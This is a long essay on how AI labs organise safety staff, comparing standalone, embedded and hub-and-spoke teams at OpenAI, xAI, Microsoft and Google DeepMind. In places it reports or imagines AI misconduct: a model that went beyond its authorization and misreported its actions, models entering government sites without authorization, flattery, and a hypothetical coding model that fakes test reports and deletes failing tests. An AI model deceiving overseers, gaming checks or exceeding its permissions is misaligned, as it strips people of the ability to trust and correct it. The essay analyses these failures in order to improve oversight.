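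Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) quoted Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and did not always disclose its actions accurately. Jain acknowledged that safety involved a trade-off.

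This is the best evidence so far that a lab can put its safety teams under a research executive and still stop a product. It is weaker evidence for involving safety staff early. OpenAI had planned the release for October and cancelled it at the end of September, so a test of the finished model seems to have led to the cancellation, much as a separate reviewer's test would have. If safety staff had shaped the training from the start, they might have caught the fault months earlier, although some of that training may predate the merger.

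A product manager might also have held this model back, because customers don't want an assistant that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it apologized for its handling of an incident in which its models had entered Australian government websites without authorization. A fault that customers wouldn't notice, found when the company was under less scrutiny, would be a harder test of the merged structure.

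Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had worked on why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, according to the three researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Advocates of embedding want safety researchers to do this kind of work, which is close to the models and useful to the people who train them.

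OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Korbak believed he was fired for warning about monitoring. He said the company had cited only how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that communicating with METR was part of his job (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, and nothing links the dismissals to the merger.

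The case does show that working closely with colleagues won't protect a specialist whose managers stop trusting her. The three sent their letter to the company's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. An embedded specialist would need a way to reach such bodies even more, because her manager may also be responsible for the launch date.

### Meta's move in 2023

Meta went further towards embedding than OpenAI, whose safety teams kept their own leader. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into its generative AI product group. It said that it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the transferred staff would continue to support such work across the company.

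Meta's assurances included no number, deadline or named person, so it is hard to say what would have broken them. The results are also hard to trace, because the former members no longer had a shared leader or a team name that outsiders could follow, and no well-known decision about a Meta model can be credited to them. They may have improved many models without anyone outside Meta noticing, or they may have become ordinary product staff within a year. When Ball wrote about Superalignment six months later, he listed Meta and Google DeepMind among the labs that had made similar moves. That shows the arrangement was popular with managers, but he gave no evidence that it had made their models safer.

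### Telling integration from dissolution

Sceptics object that executives can describe a reorganization as deeper integration whether they want safety specialists to shape every training run or to stop getting in the way. OpenAI gave that description when it broke up Superalignment in 2024, and again in 2026. Outsiders have to look at what happens afterwards to tell whether such a change strengthened safety work or got rid of it.

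The most direct evidence is what the staff are doing a year after the move. If a biosecurity specialist joins a product team and ends up spending most of her time making answers faster, the lab has eliminated a safety post without dismissing anyone. A lab could publish the number of people who spend most of their time on safety, counted the same way before and after the move. Headcount is a poor measure of influence, but a sharp fall would show that specialists had stopped doing the work that might have given them influence.

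Departures are harder to interpret. In the summer of 2026 several safety leaders left OpenAI, including Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, but so did the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites one source who described the executives' departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A more useful measure would compare the departure rates of safety specialists and the engineers who work beside them. If the specialists leave at twice the rate, something about their position is probably causing them to leave.

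Outsiders could learn more from when safety staff intervene. If embedding works, safety staff should change more rewards, data and environments before and during training, and the lab should have to cancel fewer finished models. Cancellations will also become rarer if the lab has dissolved its safety work, because nobody is looking for reasons to cancel. A fall in cancellations is therefore evidence that embedding works only if the lab also reports the early changes. It could list in each system card the training decisions that safety staff altered, with dates and the time or compute each change required. Labs have commercial reasons to leave out details, but even a count would let readers compare one model with the next.

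The Next Web proposed a simpler test for OpenAI, which is whether the company announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers the problem first. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts in OpenAI's favour, though readers can't tell from one announcement what the company chose not to pause. Readers can also watch whether its safety reports stay candid. David Robinson, who had led the writing of those reports, resigned in early October and published an essay calling the company's culture broken, Infobae reported. If later reports drop evaluations on which new models do badly, readers will have reason to suspect that safety staff have lost influence, even if OpenAI still employs them all.

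## The case for making safety every team's job, and the objection from diffused responsibility

Advocates of standalone groups and advocates of embedding disagree about who should manage a lab's safety specialists. Supporters of the shared-responsibility model doubt that the lab needs such specialists. They think the engineers who build a model should be responsible for its safety, just as they are already responsible for whether it works.

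Part of the case for making safety every team's job is that specialists are too few to check everyone's work. If a lab has 30 safety specialists and 1,000 engineers, and each engineer makes ten choices a week that could change how a model behaves, each specialist would have to review more than 300 choices a week to cover them all. Moving specialists to different teams wouldn't reduce the total, so much of the model's safety depends on how careful the engineers are when nobody is checking.

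Supporters also argue that a safety department makes engineers less careful. If an engineer knows specialists will test her reward signal before release, she has less reason to test it herself, and after a few years she may no longer know how. The specialists may assume she would have told them about anything odd. Without a department, she has nobody to leave the problem to. She can also change her code without persuading anyone, and if she has to deal with users' complaints after release, she will learn which of her choices caused them.

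The argument for making safety every team's job works best for faults that a good engineer would recognize. Anyone on a post-training team can see that a checker that reads only the last line of a log is easy to fool. But few people on that team, however responsible they felt, could judge whether an answer about growing a virus would save an attacker six months of work.

### The idea's origins in manufacturing

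Manufacturers had this argument decades ago. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese industry after the Second World War, told managers in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) to stop depending on inspection. Inspection at the end of the line catches a bad part only after the factory has paid to make it, and doesn't fix the process that will produce the next one. Deming wanted factories to build quality in from the start, and the last of his fourteen points for managers made this change everybody's job.

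Deming estimated that about 94% of troubles came from the system of work, which only managers can change, so he was not simply asking workers to try harder. Another of his points told managers to get rid of slogans and exhortations. A lab that tells its engineers safety is their job but leaves their deadlines and targets unchanged ignores most of his theory.

Armand Feigenbaum, who ran quality control at General Electric, was one of the founders of the idea that quality depends on every department, from design to delivery. But in *Total Quality Control* (1956) he warned that everybody's job can become nobody's job. He proposed keeping the shared responsibility and adding a group of specialists whose only concern was quality, to support the other departments and check their results.

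### Musk's comparison with Tesla and SpaceX

The best-known statement of the shared model in AI came from Elon Musk in February 2026. Former employees of his AI company, xAI, had told a reporter that its safety team was gone, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, had quoted them on X. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and that safety was not "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders", as Mowshowitz recorded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk added that his companies Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team either, yet made the safest car and the safest rocket.

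The remark about fake departments has some merit. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a famous leader and a public promise of chips, but still could not get them. However, this objection applies to departments without power, and a lab could address it by giving its safety department power.

SpaceX does employ safety specialists. Its job advertisement *Flight Reliability Engineer (Regulatory Affairs)* mentions a System Safety team that works with a larger group called Flight Reliability. According to another advertisement, *Flight Reliability Engineer (Dragon)*, that group coordinates launch readiness for every vehicle, verifies that the hardware, software and operations teams are prepared to fly, and leads investigations when something goes wrong. It also has programmers who build the systems for managing engineering changes and the risks they pose to the fleet, according to *Software Engineer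 (Flight Reliability)*. Hans Koenigsmann, a vice president, led this work for years. SpaceX may not call Flight Reliability a safety department, but the group does much of the same work when it checks other teams' readiness before a launch.

SpaceX has also claimed that reliability is everyone's work. While preparing to fly astronauts for NASA, it told Congress that its more than 6,000 employees were working on reliability every day. The company evidently saw no conflict between that claim and having a specialist group, and neither would Feigenbaum. Its spacecraft also had to meet NASA's safety requirements. SpaceX's record is therefore evidence for shared responsibility combined with specialists and a demanding outside customer, and can't show how well shared responsibility would work without them.

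Musk's claim about Tesla is harder to check. Mowshowitz pointed out that the company has an Environmental, Health & Safety team, but such teams usually protect workers and the environment, so this doesn't refute a claim about cars. Tesla also has its own crash laboratory, and the people who run it presumably specialize in safety. Mowshowitz also disputed that Teslas are the safest cars, but he cited weak evidence: three chatbots named Mazda and a fourth named Volvo.

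Even if Musk were right about both companies, their example might not apply to an AI lab, because engineers can learn to be careful from their own failures only if they find out about them. When a rocket fails, the engineers know within minutes and can usually trace the fault to a part. A model may give slightly dangerous help to a few people for months before anybody notices.

### What happened at xAI

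xAI is the most prominent lab whose owner has endorsed the shared model. The former employees whose remarks prompted Musk's reply had spoken to The Verge for Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One of them called safety "a dead org" and said that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as images of child sexual abuse. The other said that there was no safety work at all, that engineers sent their changes straight to users, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. In his view, Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. The new organization chart that Musk published did not mention a safety team.

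Both sources were anonymous and had left the company, so they are more reliable on how xAI used to work than on what it did after the reorganization. Musk's reply did not dispute that the department was gone, nor did it address the more specific claims about review. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, had announced his departure that same week, but *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the exact reasons for the recent departures were unclear. xAI had just merged with SpaceX, which gave staff valuable shares and a natural moment to leave. Musk said that some people had left in a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

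By then xAI was already in trouble over images. In December 2025 it had added the image-editing tools of its chatbot, Grok, to X, letting anyone with an account alter pictures. Users asked Grok to undress real women, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that between December 29 and January 8 Grok produced 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors. Both statements could be true, because the estimate also counted sexualized images without nudity.

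xAI had policies that might have limited the damage. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) described how the company watched the public's use of Grok on X and responded rapidly to risks. A newer policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), bears the date December 31, two days into the period of the estimate, and lists the potential for abuse among the kinds of model behavior that the company evaluates. During the scandal xAI restricted image generation to paying users and then blocked some edits of real people where they were illegal.

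*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in The Washington Post, indicates that the events leading to xAI's scandal began before its safety leaders left. For most of 2025, xAI had a safety team of two or three people, while some rivals had dozens in similar roles. Three senior employees who worked on product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. But the company had begun asking staff to work with sexual material in the spring, and one person who worked on its image generator estimated that Grok was already granting about 90% of requests to undress someone. The departures can't have caused a policy that was months old, though they may have made the results worse.

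The scandal is also weak evidence about diffusion of responsibility, because many people did speak up. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images. Musk was meanwhile pressing xAI to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spent talking to Grok, and the chatbot rose into the top ten free iPhone apps during the scandal. If managers had decided to accept the risk in return for growth, a team of thirty safety specialists might have been no more effective than a team of three. But safety staff at X had difficulty finding out which xAI team to warn, which does count against xAI's way of sharing responsibility. xAI could easily have solved that problem by naming a person responsible for images.

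A better test would compare the faults that reached users before and after a lab removed its safety staff, with its products, owner and targets unchanged. xAI changed nearly everything at once. In March 2026, Musk said that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The cofounder in charge of image generation left the same week.

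xAI has since advertised for the kind of specialist that a pure shared model does without. By early February it was already recruiting for its AI safety team, as Siddiqui and colleagues found, which means that the company was looking for safety staff at about the time Musk dismissed the need for a department. In June, xAI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) offered up to $440,000 a year for a product safety engineer on the team behind Imagine, Grok's image and video generator. The engineer would build filters, detection systems and tests, and would handle incidents. The advertisement now uses the name SpaceXSI, which Musk announced only in October, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported, so the company has probably edited it since June. Another post, xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, was for someone to lead a team of analysts who enforce the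 company's rules and train Grok to do the same. It has no date and may be older than Musk's remark.

An advertisement shows that managers at xAI thought somebody should work on safety full time, but it doesn't show that anyone took the job or had any influence. The Imagine post is a clear case of embedding, and the operations team looks like a small safety department.

### Experiments on bystanders

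Critics of the shared model rely on a finding from social psychology that people who share a duty may feel less bound to act on it. John Darley and Bibb Latané tested this in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms at New York University to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student could not see the others and could speak only in turn. The other voices were all recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and plead for help.

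Some students believed they were alone with the victim, some believed one other person was listening, and some believed four others were. The experimenters recorded whether each student left the room to get help before the seizure ended.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students tested | Share who sought help during the seizure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% |
| Four | 13 | 31% |

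Those who did nothing were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that they had wanted to help but worried about overreacting, and that believing others were listening had made it easier to do nothing.

The result shows that each person is less likely to act in a group. It does not show that the victim is less likely to get help, because a group contains more people who might act. If each of *n* bystanders helps with probability *p*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is

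1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If bystanders act independently, the chance that at least one helps is 84% with five bystanders at 31% each and 86% with two at 62% each. The experiment found 85% with one bystander, so the victim would have had about the same chance of getting help in all three cases. A defender of the shared model can therefore accept the experiment and still say that it doesn't matter if forty engineers each feel less responsible, provided that one of them acts.

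Richard Philpot and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Would I Be Helped?* (2019), based on security-camera recordings of 219 real arguments and assaults in public places in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander tried to help in about nine out of ten incidents, for example by calming an aggressor, pulling people apart or comforting a victim. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present.

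However, another experiment by Latané and Darley shows that the formula can fail badly. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students were filling in a questionnaire when smoke entered the room through a vent. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. If three such students had acted independently, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time, but somebody did so in only three of the eight groups of three. The students could see each other, and each seems to have taken the others' calm as a sign that there was no danger. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can affect even people who feel fully responsible.

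These studies differ in ways that matter for a lab. A street fight is easy to recognize, and everyone can see whether somebody has already stepped in. Some model faults are just as obvious to any engineer, such as a chatbot insulting its users in public. For these faults, having more engineers probably makes a quick response more likely.

A subtle fault found during training is more like the smoke. Suppose a model's score on a coding task rises faster than anyone expected. The model may have learned to program better or to cheat the checker. Twelve engineers look at the graph in a meeting, nobody seems worried, and each concludes that the others must know why the score rose. If they work remotely, they are more like the students on the intercom, since they can't see whether anyone else has checked. One of Field's sources said that xAI used a company-wide group chat to make many decisions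 about what to release. Everyone in such a chat can object, but a reader who sees no objection can't tell whether a hundred colleagues have examined the change or none have.

Engineers face some difficulties that none of these bystanders did. The students noticed the victim and the smoke without trying, whereas somebody has to look for most faults in a model, and people are probably even more willing to leave a search to others than a rescue. Engineers may also have to criticize the work of a colleague who will review their next promotion. On the other hand, colleagues can ask each other who is dealing with a problem, which the students on the intercom couldn't do. The experiments are a good reason to worry about subtle faults, but a lab can't use them to estimate how many it would miss.

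They also provide little evidence for the claim that a safety department makes everyone else careless. The reasoning behind diffusion of responsibility supports that claim to some extent, because an engineer who knows that specialists exist can leave the problem to them. But when Darley and Latané told a handful of students that the other listener had experience in a hospital emergency ward, those students helped at least as readily as the rest. The group was much too small to settle the matter.

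### The problem of many hands

Even if everyone feels responsible for safety and acts on it, a lab may be unable to determine afterwards who caused a bad outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

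The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users is an example of diffused responsibility at an AI lab. OpenAI at first attributed the flattery to a combination of changes. The engineers behind each change could truthfully say that it had passed its tests. Nobody else had the job of testing the changes together in the shared model, so the failure may not have been due to any one person's carelessness.

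Thompson thought it better to ask what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He also thought people could be at fault for their ignorance if they should have known better. He rejected the simpler options of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organization. A chief executive may have known nothing about the decision and had no practical way to find out. Blaming the whole organization is unfair to those who objected, and it lets those who did most of the harm share the blame.

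A lab can use this test only if it has recorded who decided what, which is one practical objection to making decisions in a large group chat. For the same reason, the shared model may need more paperwork than a separate department, although its supporters often dislike paperwork. Records also matter before a failure, because an engineer is more likely to read what she approves if she knows her name will be on the approval.

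### How defenders can answer

The obvious reply to the bystander experiments is to give each risk one named owner, who is then in the position of the student who believed that nobody else was listening. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) covers risks that include cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation, and a company could publish a name beside each. OpenAI kept named safety leads when it merged its safety and research teams in 2026. With a named owner, X's safety staff would have known whom to warn. The owner of a risk also can't easily claim afterwards that it belonged to another team.

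Giving each risk an owner leaves unclear who handles a danger that combines two risks, such as biology and hacking. Owners also need time, and an engineering manager who takes on biological risk in addition to her normal work will probably spend only a few hours on it before each launch, unless it becomes her full-time job, which would make her a safety specialist.

Defenders can also propose adding safety to each team's targets. A team that has to raise Grok's "user active seconds" will take harmful images more seriously if its bonus also depends on how few of them Grok produces. This is better than an appeal to conscience because it changes the system in which people work, as Deming wanted. But Deming also opposed numerical targets, because he thought people meet them at the expense of the real aim. A team could reach a target of 99% refusals on a known list of harmful requests by training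 the model on that list. To prevent this, someone outside the team has to write new tests and keep them secret, which is a safety specialist's work.

A third reply is to let anyone stop the work. In Toyota's factories, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, a team leader comes to help, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. Workers pull the cord often, so it takes no special courage. Stopping a large training run is a bigger step, because it may leave thousands of chips idle and delay dozens of colleagues, and the engineer who stops it may turn out to be wrong. A lab could limit the disruption by letting anyone pause a run at a saved checkpoint for an hour while someone investigates.

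Engineers will use this authority only if they trust their managers not to punish them for it. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, who alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. No ruling has been reported yet. Whether or not his claims are true, a lab that tells everyone to raise concerns needs someone other than their supervisors to hear them.

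A lab that adopts all three measures has people who work mainly on particular risks, people who write tests that the product teams can't see, and someone who hears complaints about managers. Most outsiders would call this a safety function. Mowshowitz made the same point against Musk, arguing that security, recruiting and documentation are also in some sense everyone's job, yet companies still employ people to do them.

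Defenders can reply that their arrangement still differs in making the manager who built the product answer for its failures. She can't excuse herself by saying that the safety team approved it. The specialists advise her, test her work and tell her superiors if she ignores them. This is a reasonable position, and a lab could adopt it with either standalone or embedded specialists. The lab would still have to decide how many specialists it needs and who should manage them.

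Some guidance combines the two in this way. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) covers defining responsibilities, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture under a single heading. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), whose safety and security chapter xAI signed, is more specific. A company can meet the code's requirement on responsibility by making the executives in charge of research and products responsible for the risks their work creates, and having an executive who runs neither monitor how they manage those risks.

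## Hub-and-spoke arrangements

A hub-and-spoke arrangement has a permanent central group, the hub, and safety staff in the model and product teams, the spokes. Even when each risk has an owner, a lab needs somebody to write tests the owners can't see and to settle their disputes with managers, and the hub does both. It also writes the safety standards that every model must meet and employs specialists whom no single team could keep busy, such as virologists. The spokes apply the standards to their teams' work and report back to the hub, including when a standard makes no sense in practice. If a spoke and a product manager can't agree, the hub takes the dispute to an executive.

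The arrangement is most useful when one team's discovery matters to others. Suppose a spoke finds that a coding model deletes failing tests instead of fixing the code. She helps her own team correct it and tells the hub, which asks the other spokes to check for the same behavior and adds a test for it to the standard. A standalone group would probably have learned of the problem later, and an embedded specialist without a hub would have had no one elsewhere whose job was to act on her warning.

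Hub-and-spoke arrangements vary widely. OpenAI could be an example, where leaders for separate risks report to the head of safety but may sit in other teams.

### The choices that decide whether it works

The central safety team has the most control over an embedded safety worker if it hires her, reviews her work and pays her from its own budget. She can then oppose a launch without risking her promotion, but the engineers may treat her as a visitor and leave her out of the conversations where they make most decisions. If the product manager hires and reviews her instead, she hears more of those conversations, but objecting puts her career at greater risk. The manager may also choose a candidate who is unlikely to object.

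A lab can split an embedded safety researcher's performance review, so that the hub judges her safety work and her team's manager judges how well she works with the team. This protects her only if the hub's assessment can earn her a promotion. If the manager writes the review and the hub only sends comments, she will soon learn that the manager's opinion counts more.

Many spokes are part-time. Companies often call them champions, a term familiar from software security, and they are usually engineers who take on safety in addition to their normal work. A lab with 60 teams could have a champion in each for one day a week, using as much staff time as 12 full-time posts, and the champions would already know the code. But in the month before a launch, champions tend to spend that day on launch work, just when the team most needs a safety check. One day a week is also too little time to become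 an expert on a subject like biological weapons. It would make sense for a lab to put full-time spokes in the teams that train its models and champions in teams whose changes carry less risk.

Moving spokes to a new team every year or two helps prevent capture, because they have less time to adopt their colleagues' view of what matters. However, a spoke who needs four months to understand a training system and leaves after twelve has spent a third of her posting learning it. A lab could instead leave the spokes in place and send engineers from their teams to the hub for six months. The engineers would return knowing the standards and the people who write them.

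The hub will eventually want to delay a model that the product lead wants to release, so the lab needs to decide in advance whether the release waits while the dispute is resolved. If it waits for an executive's decision, the product lead has a strong reason to get one quickly, whereas if it goes ahead unless an executive stops it, he can get his way by stalling. This default may matter more than the choice of executive, because executives are busy and many disputes will never reach them. However, delaying releases is expensive, and a hub that does so over trivial points will lose its authority. A lab could reserve the automatic hold for a short list of severe faults and require the hub to explain each hold within two days.

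### The faked tests, with a strong hub and a weak one

These choices would matter a great deal in the hypothetical case of the coding model that learned to report tests it had not run. The lab had two weeks until release, and retraining would take ten days.

In the strong version, the hub has hired a full-time spoke for the post-training team. The hub's standards bar the release of any model that reports work it has not done, unless an executive signs an exception. The spoke finds the fault and shows it to the engineer who wrote the checker, who fixes it that afternoon. She tells the hub the same day. The next morning, the hub asks the other spokes to examine their checkers, and one of them finds the same fault in a model due out in the spring.

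The product lead still wants to release on time, with a system prompt instruction against false reports. Because the release is on hold under the standard, he and the head of the hub go to an executive the next day. She may order the retraining and accept a delay, or sign an exception that requires the team to monitor for false reports and retrain the model by a fixed date.

In the weak version, the spoke is an engineer who has one day a week for safety but has spent those days on the launch for a month. He notices the false reports four days later than a full-time spoke would have. The hub's standard is that models should be "honest and reliable", and his manager tells him that a log file is an internal detail. He writes to the hub's shared mailbox, where two people are working through forty other requests. Retraining would take all ten of the remaining days and leave no time to repeat the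 evaluations. The hub replies with questions after the release. The manager, who writes the engineer's performance review, remembers that he emailed the hub.

Both labs could publish the same organization chart.

### Microsoft: the office and the team that explained its rules

Microsoft has left the fullest public record of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Its Office of Responsible AI writes the company's rules for AI, and for several years an Ethics and Society team helped product designers follow them. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team peaked at about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change it. Microsoft is an imperfect example for AI labs because many of its AI products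 have relied on OpenAI's models, so its safety staff often had no part in the training.

A former employee told Platformer that the office's rules were not enough because people in product teams would read its principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The Ethics and Society team showed them how the principles applied and wrote rules where none existed.

In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams and the "central hub" giving up some of its responsibilities.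 The remaining members found it hard to carry out their plans with so few people. On March 6, 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. It thanked the Ethics and Society team for "trailblazing" work. The reply may well be accurate, but Microsoft gave no figures and described those people as accountable "along with all of us at Microsoft", which makes it hard to tell dedicated safety jobs from a duty shared by all staff. Platformer counted three other groups at Microsoft still working on responsible AI.

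Montgomery called Microsoft's AI ethics team a hub, and Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, also described it as central. But much of its work was that of a good spoke, since it met with designers and applied general rules to a particular product. Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules and the teams meant to follow them, but removed the people who connected the two. Other companies may be tempted to do the same, because outsiders would notice the loss of a published standard or a product sooner than the loss of the connecting group.

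In 2022 the team's researchers found that Bing Image Creator, which used an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions, could produce images almost indistinguishable from an artist's own work when given only the artist's name and a medium. They proposed blocking the names of living artists or setting up a marketplace that would sell an artist's work to people who searched for the name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes, which would mean the team had some influence, but less than it wanted.

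### Microsoft's present structure

Microsoft now has several layers between its executives and its engineers, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A Responsible AI Council, led by Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith, meets quarterly and consists of corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Leaders in each division implement policy changes, and responsible AI champions in the product groups help with the daily work. Scott is therefore one of the two people in charge of oversight and, by Montgomery's account, was one of the two who pressed for speed in 2022. He can make engineers take the standards seriously, but he also has a strong interest in releasing products on time.

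Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews what the company calls sensitive uses, such as systems that help decide who gets health care, could cause serious injury, or could restrict people's rights. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it handled more than 450 of these cases, almost a quarter of all those submitted since 2019. Over the same year Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features.

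Microsoft sorts products before reviewing them because nobody can examine ten a day in depth. An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns the requirements that apply. This leaves more time for risky cases, but it depends on accurate descriptions from people who want to launch the product. Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting, which suggests it knows the descriptions may be inaccurate. The number of reviews shows that teams use the process, but to judge its influence, readers would need to know how many products Microsoft changed, delayed or dropped as a result.

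Two other changes address familiar weaknesses of a hub. In 2025 the office began a programme to advise teams on new AI capabilities, such as memory and controlling a computer, before a formal policy covers them, so the hub can help when a fault falls outside its standards. Microsoft also rewrote its main standard with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams, and it supplies guidance that turns the policy into engineering steps. The Ethics and Society team used to do much of this work in person. Whether the champions can replace that team depends on how much time their managers allow them and whether the work counts towards promotion.

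### Google DeepMind: a research group beside a product group

Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, reached a mixed arrangement starting from research. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), an insider account, described a single safety organization under Anca Dragan in 2024. Within it, the AGI Safety and Alignment group studied extreme risks from future systems, and the Gemini Safety group worked on safety training for current models. A reply to the forum version of the account put the AGI Safety and Alignment group at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one drew its boundaries.

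This arrangement protected long-term research from launch pressure while keeping other safety staff close to training. A single leader could move people and ideas between the two groups. The research group also did some of a hub's work: it led the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous ability and the protections required at each level, and it tested models against those levels.

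The AGI group and the Gemini teams have since begun to work more closely together. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the AGI group used to avoid problems that were priorities for Gemini because the work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The group now thinks that current models may resemble the ones that will speed up AI research, so some of its members work with Gemini teams to get its methods into the product. Neel Nanda's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, helped build misuse detectors into Gemini's safeguards. Many teams across Google now work on the framework, which was once mostly the AGI group's job.

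Shah and Farquhar credit the framework with getting Google to start on protections well before it needed them. Their example is the misuse detectors, which required changes to many parts of Google's systems. If they are right, the framework influenced work long before any launch review, which is the best thing a hub's standard can do. But they are judging their own work, and outsiders can't see what Google would have done without the framework.

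Rohin Shah, who leads the AGI group, described its role as advisory in an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. If Shah thinks something is wrong with a model, he tells Dragan, his manager. If she agrees, she takes it one step higher and recommends against the launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them all. Shah objected to the idea of a veto for his team, saying it treats safety staff as the company's adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information.

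By then Dragan had also become co-leader of Gemini's post-training. Shah regards this as an advantage because Dragan has considerable power over the model. But his warnings also go first to someone who shares responsibility for finishing it, much as they would at OpenAI under Mia Glaese. If Dragan doubts a warning, the route Shah described offers no one else to take it to. A lab could keep the benefit of her position and reduce this risk by letting the head of the research group take a serious objection to a second executive.

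Shah's account also shows why a specialist with good access may still achieve little. All of Gemini's developers contribute to a single set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. He estimated that the model must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to fluency in many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse in another respect, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are easier to change but can't solve every problem. Shah's group now needs people who can get an obvious improvement into the product, which is the role of a spoke, more than it needs people who can devise an ideal one.

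Anthropic also has separate research groups for alignment and interpretability, and a Safeguards team that works to prevent misuse. Anthropic says the Safeguards team and the staff who fine-tune Claude discuss how the model should answer sensitive requests, and that the team's findings can lead to changes in training or in the system prompt. Near a release, the system prompt is much easier to change than the training, as the self-harm faults in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed. A close link between the teams is therefore most useful months earlier, when the people who train the model can still act on the findings.

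### Two masters, too little time and unread policies

The oldest complaint about this kind of structure is that each spoke answers to two bosses. If the hub and the product manager both want something by Friday, a spoke will probably finish whatever matters to the person who writes her review. There is also a risk of diffusion of responsibility, because each boss may assume the other is supervising her. If she stops testing the team's reward signals, the manager may think the hub told her to, while the hub may think the team has nothing to test.

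Supporters can answer that safety and deadlines conflict under any arrangement, and that a second manager makes the conflict visible. With a single manager, the spoke may give way without anyone noticing. This is a good answer if the two managers talk to each other. They could agree on the spoke's priorities in writing every quarter and name the person who decides when those priorities clash.

A shortage of time is harder to fix because it can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. Hub-and-spoke needs enough people for both the central group and the teams. If a lab has 12 safety specialists and ten model and product teams, a hub of five leaves seven specialists to embed, one each, and three teams have none. xAI, with two or three safety staff for most of 2025, could not have tried this arrangement without relying on part-time champions.

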